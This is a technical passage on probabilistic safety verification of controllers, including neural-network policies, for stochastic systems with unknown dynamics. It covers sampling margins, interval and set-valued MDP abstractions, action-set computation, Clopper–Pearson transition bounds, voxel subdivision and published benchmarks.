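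If the state never moves faster than a known speed M, and δ is the time between samples, an engineer can enlarge the unsafe set to include every state closer than Mδ to an unsafe one. A lemma in *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (2014) gives this margin, which ensures that a system outside the enlarged set at every sampling instant is also safe between samples.

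Suppose the car's sideways speed never exceeds 0.5 metres per second and the sensor measures every 0.2 seconds. Then Mδ = 0.1 metres, and "inside" has to mean |x| ≤ 1.9, because a car moving outward at full speed from 1.9 reaches 2.0 by the next measurement. Half the margin is enough when the requirement applies at both ends of every interval, as safety for h steps does. From 1.95, the car can move outward for at most 0.1 seconds, reaching 2.0, before it has to turn back to be within 1.95 at the next measurement.

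The loss is larger around obstacles. For a robot with a top speed of 1 metre per second and a sample every 0.25 seconds, the full margin is 0.25 metres on every side. The obstacle on the floor grows from [4, 5] × [2, 3.5] to [3.75, 5.25] × [1.75, 3.75], which doubles its area from 1.5 to 3 square metres. The engineer has to enlarge the obstacle before drawing grid lines, because the lines must follow the enlarged faces. The goal needs no adjustment, since a robot that is in the goal at a sampling instant has arrived.

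M is a further assumption about the unknown dynamics, and it has to hold even in the strongest gust. The Lipschitz bound doesn't imply it, because L_X compares the successors of two states and doesn't limit the path between a state and its successor. Recorded transitions can refute a proposed M but cannot confirm it. For example, two consecutive offsets 0.15 metres apart rule out a top speed of 0.5 metres per second at this sampling rate.

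Faster sampling reduces the margin but changes the verification problem. At 0.1 seconds instead of 0.2, a ten-second drive has 100 steps instead of 50, and the engineer needs new data because the one-step rule f is a different function. The cells may also have to shrink. A car that moves at most 0.1 metres per step needs at least 19 steps to reach the edge of the lane from 0.1. In the finite model with one-metre cells, it can leave the lane in two steps, from C to D and then outside, because the adversary may place it at the far end of each cell. *Continuous and discrete abstractions for planning, applied to ship docking* (2019) matches cell size to sampling period for this reason, so that the ship moves two to three cells per step on average.

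### How the number of cells grows

Every state variable needs its own cuts, even if no proposition mentions it. The obstacle depends only on the robot's position, but the next position depends on speed, so a cell that covers all speeds would have very wide transition intervals. With 12 cells per axis, the count is 12 to the power of the number of variables:

| State variables | Cells |
|---|---|
| 2 | 144 |
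| 4 | 20,736 |
| 6 | 2,985,984 |

DARSY's temperature-control benchmarks use this grid with two, three and four variables, which gives 145, 1,729 and 20,737 states, including the absorbing state. The number of transitions grows even faster. In the four-variable benchmark, which has 16 inputs, the interval MDP contains about 430 million transitions, or roughly 1,300 possible successors for each cell and input (about six per axis). At six successors per axis, a six-variable model of a fixed controller, with one action per cell, would have about 139 billion transitions and need some three billion samples at 1,000 per cell.

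A finer grid often gives tighter bounds, although Gracia and Lahijanian warn that it can also make them worse. The number of cells it adds depends on the dimension. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) bounds the probability of staying in [−1, 1] for ten steps, first with 20 cells of width 0.1 and then with 100 cells of width 0.02. In six dimensions, the same refinement would multiply the number of cells by 5⁶, or 15,625. According to the paper, how best to discretise the safe set without such a large increase in cells is still an open question.

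Reducing the number of variables first can help far more than a better grid. In the ship-docking study, computing a controller for a simplified model with 50 intervals on each of three axes (125,000 cells) took 15 hours on a 24-core server, and the controller worked from 93% of the cells. Applying the same method directly to the full model took more than a week with only 19 intervals per axis and found a working controller for 0.04% of the cells.

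## Putting the learned controller into the finite model

A policy computed by DARSY applies one input throughout each cell, whereas a trained network uses the exact state. Suppose the car obeys x⁺ = x + 0.5u + noise, with steering u between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right). The network applies u = −20x up to the steering limit, which it reaches when the car is offset by 0.05 metres to either side. In cell C = [0, 1), it applies −0.4 at x = 0.02 and −1 at x = 0.5. The finite model records only that the car is in C, which does not determine the next input.

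Engineers can deal with this either by treating the car and the network as a single system without inputs, or by keeping the actions in the model and working out which ones the network might take in each cell.

### Treating the closed loop as one system

In the closed loop, a transition is a pair of successive states. Nazeri and colleagues say that suitable data can come from closed-loop operation, so logs of the running controller can be used. Each cell has one action, and the finite model is an interval Markov chain.

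The enclosures now need a Lipschitz constant for the closed loop, because two states in the same cell can lead to different inputs. Let L_π be a bound on the network's steepness, so that |π(x₁) − π(x₂)| ≤ L_π · |x₁ − x₂|. Putting u = π(x) into the two-constant Lipschitz bound gives, under the same noise value η,

|f(x₁, π(x₁), η) − f(x₂, π(x₂), η)|
≤ L_X · |x₁ − x₂| + L_U · |π(x₁) − π(x₂)|
≤ (L_X + L_U · L_π) · |x₁ − x₂|.

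The closed-loop constant is therefore L_X + L_U · L_π. For this car, L_X = 1, L_U = 0.5 and L_π = 20, so the constant is 1 + 0.5 · 20 = 11. An enclosure for a sample from the centre of a one-metre cell extends 5.5 metres to each side, which is more than the width of the lane. If the constant were L_X alone, the enclosure would extend half a metre. Shrinking every cell by a factor of 11 brings the 5.5 metres down to half a metre, but increases the number of cells from 4 to 44. With four state variables, the same change would multiply the number of cells by 11⁴, or 14,641.

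The formula often overstates the true constant because it assumes that steering always increases the distance between two cars, while a good controller reduces it. If the network steered by u = −x, the formula would give 1.5, but the closed loop would be x⁺ = 0.5x + noise, with a true constant of 0.5.

Unlike L_X and L_U, L_π describes a function that the engineer knows. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, and multiplying the norms of their weight matrices gives a valid but often very loose L_π. The engineer can also calculate a separate L_π for each cell, since an enclosure only compares states within one cell. The example network is steep only between −0.05 and 0.05, and extra cuts at those two offsets produce six cells. In the four outer cells the steering is constant, so L_π is 0 and the closed-loop constant is 1. The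 two inner cells still have a closed-loop constant of 11, but they are so narrow that the enclosure around a sample taken at the centre of the cell extends only 0.275 metres to each side.

A network that chooses from a list of actions has no finite L_π. It typically scores each action, and the controller takes the highest-scoring one. Suppose the actions are full left, straight and full right, and the choice changes from straight to full left at x = 0.3. Under the same gust, cars at 0.2999 and 0.3001 land about 0.5 metres apart, which is 2,500 times their original distance. This ratio grows without bound as the cars start closer together on either side of 0.3, so no constant satisfies the inequality.

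A cut at exactly 0.3 would solve the problem, because the action would be the same throughout each piece and L_X would be enough. With several state variables, however, the boundary between two actions is a surface that may be slanted or curved, and cells with sides parallel to the axes cannot follow such a surface exactly. Some cells will then contain states with different actions, and the finite model has to allow for all of those actions.

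### Finding every action the network can take in a cell

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) keeps the actions in the model. For each cell c, it computes a set A_c that contains every action the network takes anywhere in c. It does this with a network verification tool, which derives guaranteed facts about a network's outputs over a region of inputs. A_c may include actions the network never takes in c, since these can only loosen the final bound, but omitting an action the network does take can make the bound false. Evaluating the network at many points is therefore not enough, because the network may take a different action in a thin strip between them.

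Their calculation works with the probability of failure rather than of safety. Let P(c) be the bound on the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state from anywhere in c. It is 1 for any cell that overlaps the unsafe set. For every other cell,

P(c) = max over a in A_c of Σ T(c′ | c, a) · P(c′),

where the sum runs over all cells c′ and T gives the transition probabilities. Because P measures failure, the maximum picks the worst action the network might take.

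T also has to cover every state in c. Katz and colleagues assume that each action has finitely many outcomes with known probabilities p₁, …, p_n. For outcome i, they find all the cells that a system starting anywhere in c could land in, then assign the whole of p_i to the worst of them:

T(c′ | c, a) = sum of p_i over all outcomes i whose worst reachable cell is c′.

Suppose a car is in D = [1, 2], this time with invented outcomes. Steering left moves it 1.1 metres to the left with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 a gust pushes it 0.1 metres to the right instead. The first outcome lands in [−0.1, 0.9], which overlaps B and C, and the second in [1.1, 2.1], which overlaps D and the outside. If the current failure bounds are 0.01 for B, 0.02 for C, 0.2 for D and 1 for the outside, then using the larger bound for each outcome gives steering left a failure bound of 0.9 · 0.02 + 0.1 ·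 1 = 0.118. This treats every gust as pushing the car out of the lane, although only cars that start beyond 1.9 would leave.

If driving straight from D has a failure bound of 0.28, and the network drives straight only between 1.40 and 1.41, the bound for the whole cell is still 0.28 because the calculation allows any action in A_c at any state in c.

Gracia and Lahijanian call models with this structure set-valued MDPs and prove that, for a given partition of states and disturbances, their bounds are at least as tight as those of an interval MDP. In a set-valued MDP, each group of cells is reached with a fixed probability, and an adversary then chooses within the group. In the example, an interval MDP would instead give D and the outside separate intervals, each allowing a probability of up to 0.1. The adversary could then assign 0.1 to both, although both outcomes come from the same gust,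 and the failure bound for steering left would rise from 0.118 to 0.136.

### Cutting cells where the action changes

Katz and colleagues choose the partition so that few cells contain more than one action. Their algorithm keeps a list of cells to examine:

1. Start with one cell that covers the network's whole input space.
2. Take a cell off the list and compute its action set with the verification tool.
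3. If the set has more than one action and the cell is larger than a chosen minimum size, split it and put the pieces on the list.
4. Otherwise keep the cell, and continue until the list is empty.

The resulting partition has large cells where the network's action is constant and small cells along the boundaries between actions. An engineer can make it respect the safety propositions as well by starting from a label-preserving partition, since splitting a cell never mixes labels.

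Calls to the verification tool are slow, so a faster version first evaluates the network at the corners of the cell. If the network gives different actions at two corners, the cell needs splitting anyway, and the algorithm splits it only along the axes where neighbouring corners disagree. For the largest problem in the study, this version took 656 seconds. Splitting along every axis took 2,500 seconds, and Katz and colleagues estimate 16,000 for a uniform grid of the smallest cells. But the number of corners doubles with each additional input, and they say the method will not scale well to networks with image inputs.

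The test networks advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft and are loosely modelled on ACAS X, a family of real systems. Their inputs are the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft and the time until the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. There is a separate network for each of the nine possible previous advisories. Each network has five hidden layers of 25 ReLU units and scores the nine advisories, such as "do not climb". The system fails if the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically when their horizontal separation drops below 500 feet.

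The first experiments fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed at 90 feet per second downward. The table gives the largest failure bound over all cells with 40 seconds left. An additional rule splits a cell when the failure bounds of the cells reachable through a single outcome differ by more than the "successor threshold".

| Cells split by | Number of cells | Solving time (s) | Failure bound |
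|---|---|---|---|
| action only | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
| action, successor threshold 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 1.0 |
| action, successor threshold 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| action, successor threshold 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| as above, plus a second action rule | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

Knowing the network's actions almost everywhere was not enough to get a useful bound. The first partition followed the boundaries between advisories, but its bound was still 1.0 because the worst-case choice of successor cells added too much error at every step. The second action rule, which splits a cell when its possible actions have very different failure bounds, quadrupled the solving time but lowered the bound by less than 0.004.

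The calculation for the full problem, in which the other aircraft's vertical speed can vary, took about ten days on nine processor cores. It gave a failure bound of 0.0605 over all states with 40 seconds left, and 0.0473 when both aircraft started in level flight. In the slices that Katz and colleagues plotted, the bounds were close to estimates from 1,000 simulations and never below them. Their model assumes that the aircraft accelerates against its advisory 20% of the time, so the bounds allow for a good deal of pilot error. Using the method, they also found a bounds error in how they had generated the networks.

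### Splitting by action and policies that choose at random

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid one source of looseness in this approach by dividing each cell into pieces in which the network always takes the same action. They calculate each action's successors only from the pieces where the network takes that action. The adversary then chooses a piece instead of an action, so it cannot combine an action from one part of the cell with a starting point in another.

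To find the pieces for an action a, they add a layer to the network whose output is negative where the network chooses a and positive elsewhere. They then calculate a lower and an upper bound on this output over the cell. If both bounds are negative, the network always chooses a there, and if both are positive, it never does. If zero lies between them, they use branch and bound, halving the cell and repeating the calculation on each half, down to a chosen precision. They calculate the successors by abstract interpretation, which propagates boxes of states through the equations and returns boxes that are guaranteed to contain the results.

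The two benchmarks are a pendulum with two state variables and a cart balancing a pole with four. The motion is deterministic except that each action has a 0.2 probability of executing twice, which imitates a faulty actuator. Over 7 steps, the pendulum model grew to about 160,000 states, or 225,000 after refinement, and took about 50 minutes. The cart model had up to 75,000 states and took about 30 minutes. For part of the pendulum's starting region, the bound on the probability of failure was exactly zero.

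Some trained networks choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) handles these networks with an interval MDP. The intervals describe how much the network's action probabilities vary within a region, rather than sampling error. The dynamics are deterministic and known.

The network produces a score z_j for each action j and takes that action with probability e^(z_j) divided by the sum of e^(z_i) over all actions i. Bacci and Parker find the smallest and largest value of each score over a region by mixed-integer linear programming, which is optimisation with linear constraints where some variables, here those indicating which ReLU units are active, must be whole numbers. An action's probability is highest when its own score is at its maximum and the others are at their minimum,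 and lowest in the reverse case. If action 1 has scores in [1, 2] and action 2 in [0, 0.5], the probability of action 1 is at most e²/(e² + e⁰), or about 0.88, and at least e¹/(e¹ + e^0.5), or about 0.62. Bacci and Parker split regions until every probability range is narrower than a chosen threshold.

They verified three benchmarks, and the horizons below are typically the longest they could check within three hours:

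- For a bouncing ball that a paddle has to keep in motion, over 20 steps, the failure bound was 0. With a larger starting region, boxes gave a bound of 0.63 in 30 minutes, while octagons gave 0 in 33 minutes.
- For a car following another at a safe distance, over 7 steps, the bound ranged from 0.62 in 29 minutes to 0.031 in 152 minutes, depending on the shape and fineness of the regions.
- For a pendulum, over 6 steps, the bound was 0.057 after about 70 minutes.

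All three studies assume the dynamics are known. Katz and colleagues wrote down the equations of motion and the probability of each acceleration, and Bacci and Parker need a formula for the next state. The bounds hold for those equations, but a real aircraft or pendulum may behave differently.

### Combining action sets with estimated transitions

When the dynamics are unknown, the engineer can keep the action sets and replace the known transition probabilities with intervals estimated from data. Badings and colleagues already estimate an interval for every cell, action and successor cell. For a finite list of inputs, their method needs only L_X, so neither L_U nor the steepness of the network matters. Let Γ(c, a) be the set of successor distributions that the intervals allow from cell c under action a. The safety bound with k steps completed is then

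V_k(c) = min over a in A_c, and over μ in Γ(c, a), of Σ μ(c′) · V_{k+1}(c′)

for every safe cell c. It is 0 for unsafe cells at every step and 1 for safe cells at the last step.

The bound is sound because A_c contains the network's action at every state in c, so the adversary can still reproduce the real system's behaviour if the intervals are valid. The verification tool's result is certain, so the allowed error probability β only has to cover errors in the estimated intervals.

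The network analysis needs no transition data, so the engineer can do it and adapt the partition to the network before collecting any samples. Most cells should then have a single action, and the engineer only has to sample the actions in A_c. If retraining changes the action sets, the engineer can reuse these data and sample only the new combinations of cell and action. By contrast, a closed-loop data set describes one version of the network, so any change in the network's behaviour requires new data.

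For continuous steering, the engineer can divide the input range into slots and use the verification tool to find which slots the network's output can reach. Nazeri and colleagues also group inputs, but their computed policy applies only one representative input per group. A trained network may apply any input in the slot, so the enclosure has to grow by L_U times the distance from the sampled input to the farthest input in the slot. If L_U = 0.5 and each slot is 0.1 wide and sampled at its middle, this adds 0.025 metres to each side, however sharply the network's output varies.

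Each part of this combination has been published, but as of October 2026 no published work appears to have carried it out end to end. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) describes model-checking methods for trained policies as dependent on known transition dynamics, and says that recent studies without a model instead put statistical guarantees on the policy's outcomes. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) separates methods that check one decision at a time from those that follow the system over several steps. A network verification tool on its own belongs to the first group, because the set of actions it computes doesn't show where those actions lead.

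The closest recent work seems to be *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026), which aims to verify a given deterministic policy over a finite horizon when the dynamics are unknown. It appears to use sets of predicted states, calibrated on data, rather than a finite abstraction. Bacci and Parker (2022) mention an earlier approach that learns an approximate model of the environment and gives guarantees with a stated confidence.

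### Who chooses the action

The most damaging error in this construction is letting the solver choose the action in the controller's favour. Suppose a car in D stays on the road for one more step with probability at least 0.95 if it steers left, 0.80 if it goes straight and 0.30 if it steers right. The verification tool finds that the network may steer left or go straight.

| Who chooses | Actions allowed | Result | What the result describes |
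|---|---|---|---|
| solver | all three | 0.95 | the best available policy |
| solver | left, straight | 0.95 | the best policy within the action sets |
| adversary | left, straight | 0.80 | the trained network |
| adversary | all three | 0.30 | every possible controller |

If the network goes straight throughout D, its true probability may be as low as 0.80, and a report of 0.95 would be false. Restricting the solver to the action sets does not fix this, because the network may still take the worse of the two actions. More data does not help either, because 0.95 is correct for a different controller.

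The error is easy to make with software built for synthesis, such as DARSY, which maximises the probability of success over actions, so its maximum is the optimistic choice. Katz and colleagues also maximise over actions, but they compute the probability of failure, so their maximum is the pessimistic choice.

Changing the operator may not be enough. Nazeri and colleagues note that the maximum and minimum can be swapped, but each action in their model means "head for cell j" rather than a particular steering input, and applies whichever input makes reaching that cell most likely. Their soundness theorem covers only policies that choose inputs this way, which a trained network doesn't do. To verify a network, the engineer has to rebuild the model with the network's own inputs as actions.

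To check for this mistake, the engineer can replace the trained network with one that always steers off the road, recompute the action sets and run the calculation again. The safety bound should fall to nearly zero. If it stays at 0.95, the solver is still choosing the actions instead of the network.

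## Estimating transition probabilities by counting

An engineer can estimate a transition probability by counting. If 30 of 1,000 recorded transitions from cell D end off the road, the estimate is 0.03. This is a good estimate in a finite system, because the transition probabilities are the same on every visit to a state. But the car may be at a different offset each time it visits a cell, so its probability of leaving the road can differ between visits.

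### Why plain frequencies fail

Suppose the noiseless system x⁺ = x + 0.4 has one safe cell, [0, 1), and an unsafe set that starts at 1. From this cell, the system enters the unsafe set in one step exactly when it starts at 0.6 or above. If the recorded states are spread evenly over the cell, 40% of the transitions end in the unsafe set, so the estimated exit probability is 0.4, even though a system at 0.9 is certain to fail at the next step.

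More data narrow the confidence interval but do not correct the estimate. With a million transitions, the usual 95% confidence interval is about [0.399, 0.401]. This is correct for the average over the cell, but the exit probability of each individual state is either 0 or 1. The frequency also depends on where the samples start. It is 0 if they all start at the centre and 0.8 if they are spread evenly over the upper half.

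The error carries over to longer runs. A Markov chain with an exit probability of 0.4 stays in the region for three steps with probability 0.6³, or about 0.22. The real system always leaves within three steps, because they add 1.2 to a state that was at least 0.

The finite model must therefore include the whole range of probabilities within a cell. For a transition from cell c to cell c′, let p(x) be the probability that a system at x is in c′ one step later. Nazeri and colleagues, in their paper on unknown dynamics, define the interval for this transition as the range from the minimum to the maximum of p(x) over all x in c. In the example, the exit interval is [0, 1], which is correct but gives no information about the exit probability.

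### Counting sets instead of points

No data set contains repeated trials from every state in a cell, so the engineer can't estimate p(x) state by state. The method gets around this by following all the states in the cell together. Fix one noise value, and let F be the set of successors of all states in c under that value. If F lies wholly inside c′, every state in c moves to c′. If F does not touch c′, no state does. It follows that

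P(F lies inside c′) ≤ min p(x) ≤ max p(x) ≤ P(F touches c′).

The two outer probabilities depend on the noise alone, so repeated noise draws can estimate them.

The outer bounds can be much further apart than the inner two. Suppose x⁺ = x + noise, with the noise uniform between 0 and 2, and consider the transition from [0, 1) to [1, 2). Its probability is 0.5 from every state. But F is one unit wide and starts at the noise value, so it fits into [1, 2) only if the noise is exactly 1, and it touches [1, 2) for almost every noise value. The outer bounds are therefore 0 and 1. They are this far apart because different noise values take different states to the target, even though every state has the same chance of reaching it.

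A recorded transition shows only one point of F, so Nazeri and colleagues work with its enclosure, which contains all of F. For a transition from x to x⁺ under input u, the enclosure is a ball around x⁺ with radius

r = L_X · (distance from x to the farthest state in c) + L_U · (distance from u to the modelled input).

The second term is zero if the engineer sampled exactly the input that the model describes. It also disappears for closed-loop data, where the closed-loop constant replaces L_X.

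For a fixed controller, the procedure for each pair of cells is then:

1. Take the M recorded transitions that start in c.
2. Draw the enclosure around each successor.
3. Count the enclosures that lie wholly inside c′. Call this number M_in.
4. Count the enclosures that touch c′, including those inside it. Call this number M_touch.
5. Turn M_in into a lower bound on the transition probability and M_touch into an upper bound.

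An enclosure contains the set F it stands for, so it fits inside c′ no more often than F does and touches c′ at least as often. Both errors can only widen the interval, so the bounds stay valid.

An experiment in *Probabilities Are Not Enough* illustrates what happens when the sets of possible successors are too small. Badings and colleagues computed controllers for a drone whose mass could be anything from 0.75 to 1.25 kg. Their sets covered every mass in that range, while a baseline used the nominal mass of 1 kg. They then simulated drones with other masses. At the ends of the range, their own controllers met the computed bound from every starting state, but the baseline's fell short of its bound from 6% of them. The baseline neglected variation in the mass, which is the same kind of mistake as neglecting variation in the position within a cell.

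### From counts to bounds

The fractions M_in/M and M_touch/M are still estimates, and an unlucky data set can make either of them too favourable. Nazeri and colleagues correct for this with the Clopper–Pearson interval, a method from 1934. The lower bound P_lb solves

β/2 = Σ (M choose ℓ) · P_lb^ℓ · (1 − P_lb)^(M−ℓ), summed over ℓ from M_in to M,

and the upper bound P_ub solves

β/2 = Σ (M choose ℓ) · P_ub^ℓ · (1 − P_ub)^(M−ℓ), summed over ℓ from 0 to M_touch.

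If M_in is 0, the lower bound is 0, and if M_touch equals M, the upper bound is 1. The first sum is the probability of M_in or more successes in M trials, each with success probability P_lb. The lower bound is therefore the success probability at which a count at least as high as the observed one has probability β/2. Standard statistical software solves both equations using quantiles of the beta distribution.

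The sums are binomial probabilities, which are correct for M independent trials with the same chance of success. Whether F lies inside c′ depends only on the noise value, and the noise values are independent draws from one distribution, so the number of sets F inside c′ is binomial. The number of enclosures inside c′ may not be, because transitions from the edge of a cell have larger enclosures than those from the centre, and larger enclosures are less likely to fit. But this number never exceeds the number of sets F inside c′, and a smaller count gives a smaller P_lb, so the lower bound is valid wherever in the cell the samples start. The same argument with the inequalities reversed covers P_ub.

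In their paper on unknown dynamics, Nazeri and colleagues describe the counts as binomial, with the minimum and maximum of p(x) as success probabilities. Strictly speaking, the success probabilities are P(F lies inside c′) and P(F touches c′), as the uniform-noise example shows. Their earlier paper on additive noise distinguishes these probabilities from the minimum and maximum of p(x), and the theorem holds either way.

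### A worked example for the edge of the lane

Suppose an engineer has recorded 1,000 transitions from the centre of cell D = [1, 2] with the controller running, and knows that the closed-loop constant is 0.5. The farthest state in D is 0.5 metres from the centre, so each enclosure extends 0.25 metres to either side of the observed successor. An enclosure lies inside C = [0, 1) if the successor is between 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose 700 successors fall in that range, 200 fall between 0.75 and 1.25, where the enclosure straddles C and D, and 100 fall between 1.25 and 1.75, where it lies inside D. With β = 0.05/10,000 for each interval, the counts give these bounds:

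| Next cell | Enclosures inside | Enclosures touching | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 700 | 900 | [0.631, 0.938] |
| D | 100 | 300 | [0.062, 0.369] |
| A | 0 | 0 | [0, 0.0128] |
| B | 0 | 0 | [0, 0.0128] |
| outside (U) | 0 | 0 | [0, 0.0128] |

Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that can be computed by hand, with a margin of √(ln(2/β)/(2M)) on each side of the estimate, which is √(12.9/2000), or about 0.080. For C this gives [0.62, 0.98]. The Clopper–Pearson interval always lies within Hoeffding's, because Hoeffding's inequality bounds the same binomial sums from above. The Clopper–Pearson interval is narrower by the most near 0 and 1, where the estimate varies less by chance than Hoeffding's formula assumes.

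The last row matters most for safety. None of the 1,000 enclosures touches the outside, but the upper bound is still above zero. If the true probability of touching the outside were q, the chance of no touches in 1,000 trials would be (1 − q)^1000. Setting this equal to β/2 gives the upper bound q = 1 − (β/2)^(1/1000), or about 0.0128. The model must therefore allow a car in D to leave the road with a probability of more than 1% at each step, and this risk accumulates over the horizon. Hoeffding's inequality would have given a bound of 0.080, about six times as large.

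More data reduce the sampling error, but not equally fast everywhere:

| Transitions from D | Hoeffding margin | Upper bound with no touches |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.0128 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.0013 |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.00013 |

The margin shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of samples, and the bound for an untouched cell shrinks inversely with the number itself. If the counts of 700 and 900 stay the same share of the samples as more are drawn, the interval for C approaches [0.7, 0.9] but gets no narrower than that, because the remaining width comes from the size of the enclosures.

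### Dividing the allowed error over all intervals

A finite model contains many intervals, and the proof of soundness holds only if all of them are correct. If each of 20 intervals is correct with 95% probability, one will be wrong on average. By the union bound, the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities. To be 95% confident in a model with up to 10,000 intervals, the engineer therefore gives each one an error probability of 0.05/10,000. The union bound does not require the errors to be independent, so the same data can be used to estimate several intervals.

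The bound depends on β through a logarithm, so a much smaller β loosens it only modestly. The lane has four safe cells with five possible successors each, which makes 20 intervals, and the absorbing outside state needs no data. Dividing 0.05 by 20 instead of 10,000 would lower the bound for a successor cell that no sample reached from 0.0128 to 0.0067. A model with 500 times as many intervals therefore needs less than twice as many samples for the same bound.

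The division accounts for only one look at the data. Suppose an engineer who wants a safety bound of 0.95 gets 0.93, collects another 1,000 transitions per cell and recomputes the bound with the same β, stopping when the result is good enough. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) points out that this breaks the guarantee. Each interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, but here the engineer decides when to stop by looking at the results, and will tend to stop when chance has made them favourable. If the loop can go on indefinitely, some stopping rules will, with probability one, return an interval that excludes the true value. According to the paper, most published methods that repeat this loop make this mistake.

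The engineer can avoid this problem by fixing the number of samples before the first calculation. If that is impractical, the engineer can split the error probability over the rounds, for example β/2 for the first, β/4 for the second and so on, so the total never exceeds β. Kueffner and colleagues prefer confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold for all sample sizes at once. On finite MDPs, their implementation needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art, partly because it also directs sampling to where it is most useful.

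### Voxels

If the enclosures are too large to fit into any cell, M_in is 0 for every cell, and so is every lower bound. Nazeri and colleagues shrink the enclosures by dividing each cell into smaller pieces called voxels. They compute an interval for each voxel from the transitions that start there, and give the cell the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound among its voxels. The finite model still has one state per cell, so the voxels add computation to the estimation but not to the later safety calculation.

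In the example with uniform noise, ten voxels per cell make F a tenth of a unit wide. The probability that F lies inside [1, 2) rises from 0 to 0.45, and the probability that F touches [1, 2) falls from 1 to 0.55. For x⁺ = x + 0.4, the combined interval is still [0, 1], because the voxels above 0.6 always exit the cell and those below never do. Voxels remove the looseness that comes from moving a whole cell as one block, but where the states in a cell behave differently, only smaller cells tighten the interval.

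Nazeri and colleagues do not say how many voxels a cell needs, but their definitions imply a necessary condition. Suppose every cell is a cube of width w with k voxels per axis, and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, so a ball is also a cube.

- A voxel is w/k wide, so the state in it that is farthest from a sample is at least w/(2k) away. The distance is exactly w/(2k) only for a sample at the centre.
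- With a Lipschitz constant L, the radius of the enclosure is at least L · w/(2k).
- The enclosure is therefore at least L/k cell widths across.

If L/k is greater than 1, no enclosure fits into a cell. If L/k equals 1, an enclosure fits only when the successor lands exactly on the centre of the target cell, which has probability zero when the noise has a density. A positive lower bound for a cell of the partition therefore requires k > L, however many samples the engineer collects. With Euclidean distance and n state variables, the condition is stricter, k > L · √n.

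The adversary can still avoid the target even though the probabilities must add up to 1. It would have to send some probability to the target only if the upper bounds of the other successors added up to less than 1. When none of the M enclosures fits into the target, each one touches at least one other state, so the touching counts of the other states add up to at least M and their upper bounds to at least 1.

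Smaller cells do not relax the condition k > L, because the enclosures and the targets shrink together. The bound can still be poor when k > L, because the successor of a voxel's centre has to land in the middle part of the target, which is 1 − L/k cell widths across. For L = 1 and two state variables, this part makes up 25% of the target's area with two voxels per axis, 44% with three and 81% with ten.

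A safety bound can be useful even when all these lower bounds are zero. In the lane example, a car in D moves outside with probability at most 0.0128, so it survives one step with probability at least 0.987. The same can hold for reaching a goal made up of many small cells, provided that few enclosures touch anything outside the goal. The condition is decisive when the system has to reach one particular cell.

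With n state variables and k voxels per axis, each cell has kⁿ voxels, and each voxel needs its own samples. The lane controller, with its closed-loop constant of 0.5, needs no subdivision. The steep network from the previous section has a constant of 11 by the general formula, so it would need 12 voxels per axis, or 20,736 per cell if the system had four state variables.

### The car-parking experiment

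Nazeri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that has to reach a parking space without hitting two walls, with no time limit. The car's state is its position in the plane. The inputs are a heading and a speed between −0.2 and 0.2, and each step moves the car by ten times its speed. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 disturbs the speed, the heading and both coordinates. The noise in the speed alone shifts the car by about one unit per step, while the largest commanded movement is two units.

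The partition has 12 × 12 cells. The paper gives the safe area as [−10, 10] in both directions, which puts the parking space [10, 11] × [10, 11] outside it. This is presumably a misprint, since the walls and the parking space fit a 12 × 12 grid of unit cells.

The algorithm built an interval MDP with 144 states, 827 actions and 8,199 transitions from 200 million observed transitions. Building it with 3 × 3 voxels per cell took about 72 minutes on a two-core machine, and the model checker PRISM then found a policy in less than a second. The bounds were vacuous with one voxel per cell but informative with 2 × 2 and 3 × 3. The policy from the 3 × 3 version behaved safely in 100 simulated runs.

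The bound is vacuous with one voxel per cell because the condition k > L fails. The car's next position is its current position plus a term that depends only on the input and the noise. Two cars with the same input and noise therefore stay the same distance apart after a step, so L_X = 1. With one voxel per cell, k is also 1, and no enclosure fits into the parking space. The adversary can then keep the car out of the space forever, even with a perfect driver and unlimited data. A positive bound requires at least two voxels per axis.

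The benchmark also depends on how the inputs were sampled. The effect of a small change in heading is proportional to the disturbed speed, which is unbounded because its noise is normally distributed, so no finite L_U exists. This does not affect the experiment, because every sample uses one of 121 representative inputs and the policy applies only those. The missing bound would matter for a trained network with a continuous output, which could apply other inputs.

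The stated confidence of 95% is less well supported than the rest. Nazeri and colleagues divide 0.05 by 10,000 because the model has fewer than 10,000 transitions. But in each voxel the algorithm computes intervals for all 121 inputs and keeps the input that seems most likely to reach the intended cell, and the estimate for the input it keeps is often too high by chance. To cover every candidate, they would have to divide 0.05 by about 23 million intervals (144 cells × 9 voxels × 121 inputs × 145 possible successors). By Hoeffding's formula, this would widen the margins by roughly 26%.

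The model also includes only about ten of 145 successors per action. Each voxel and input had about 1,275 samples, so the Clopper–Pearson formula gives an upper bound of about 0.01 on the probability of reaching even a successor that no sample reached. Omitting these successors sets their probabilities to zero, which finite data cannot establish. DARSY avoids this problem by counting everything outside a preselected area as an exit.

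In verification, the controller is fixed before the data arrive, so no inputs are selected and the problem with them does not arise. β then does not have to be divided among the voxels either. The cell's lower bound is the smallest of its voxels' lower bounds, so it can be too high only if the bound for the voxel with the true minimum is too high. Only that voxel's interval has to hold, and the same reasoning applies to the upper bound.

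### Sampling the dynamics and the noise separately

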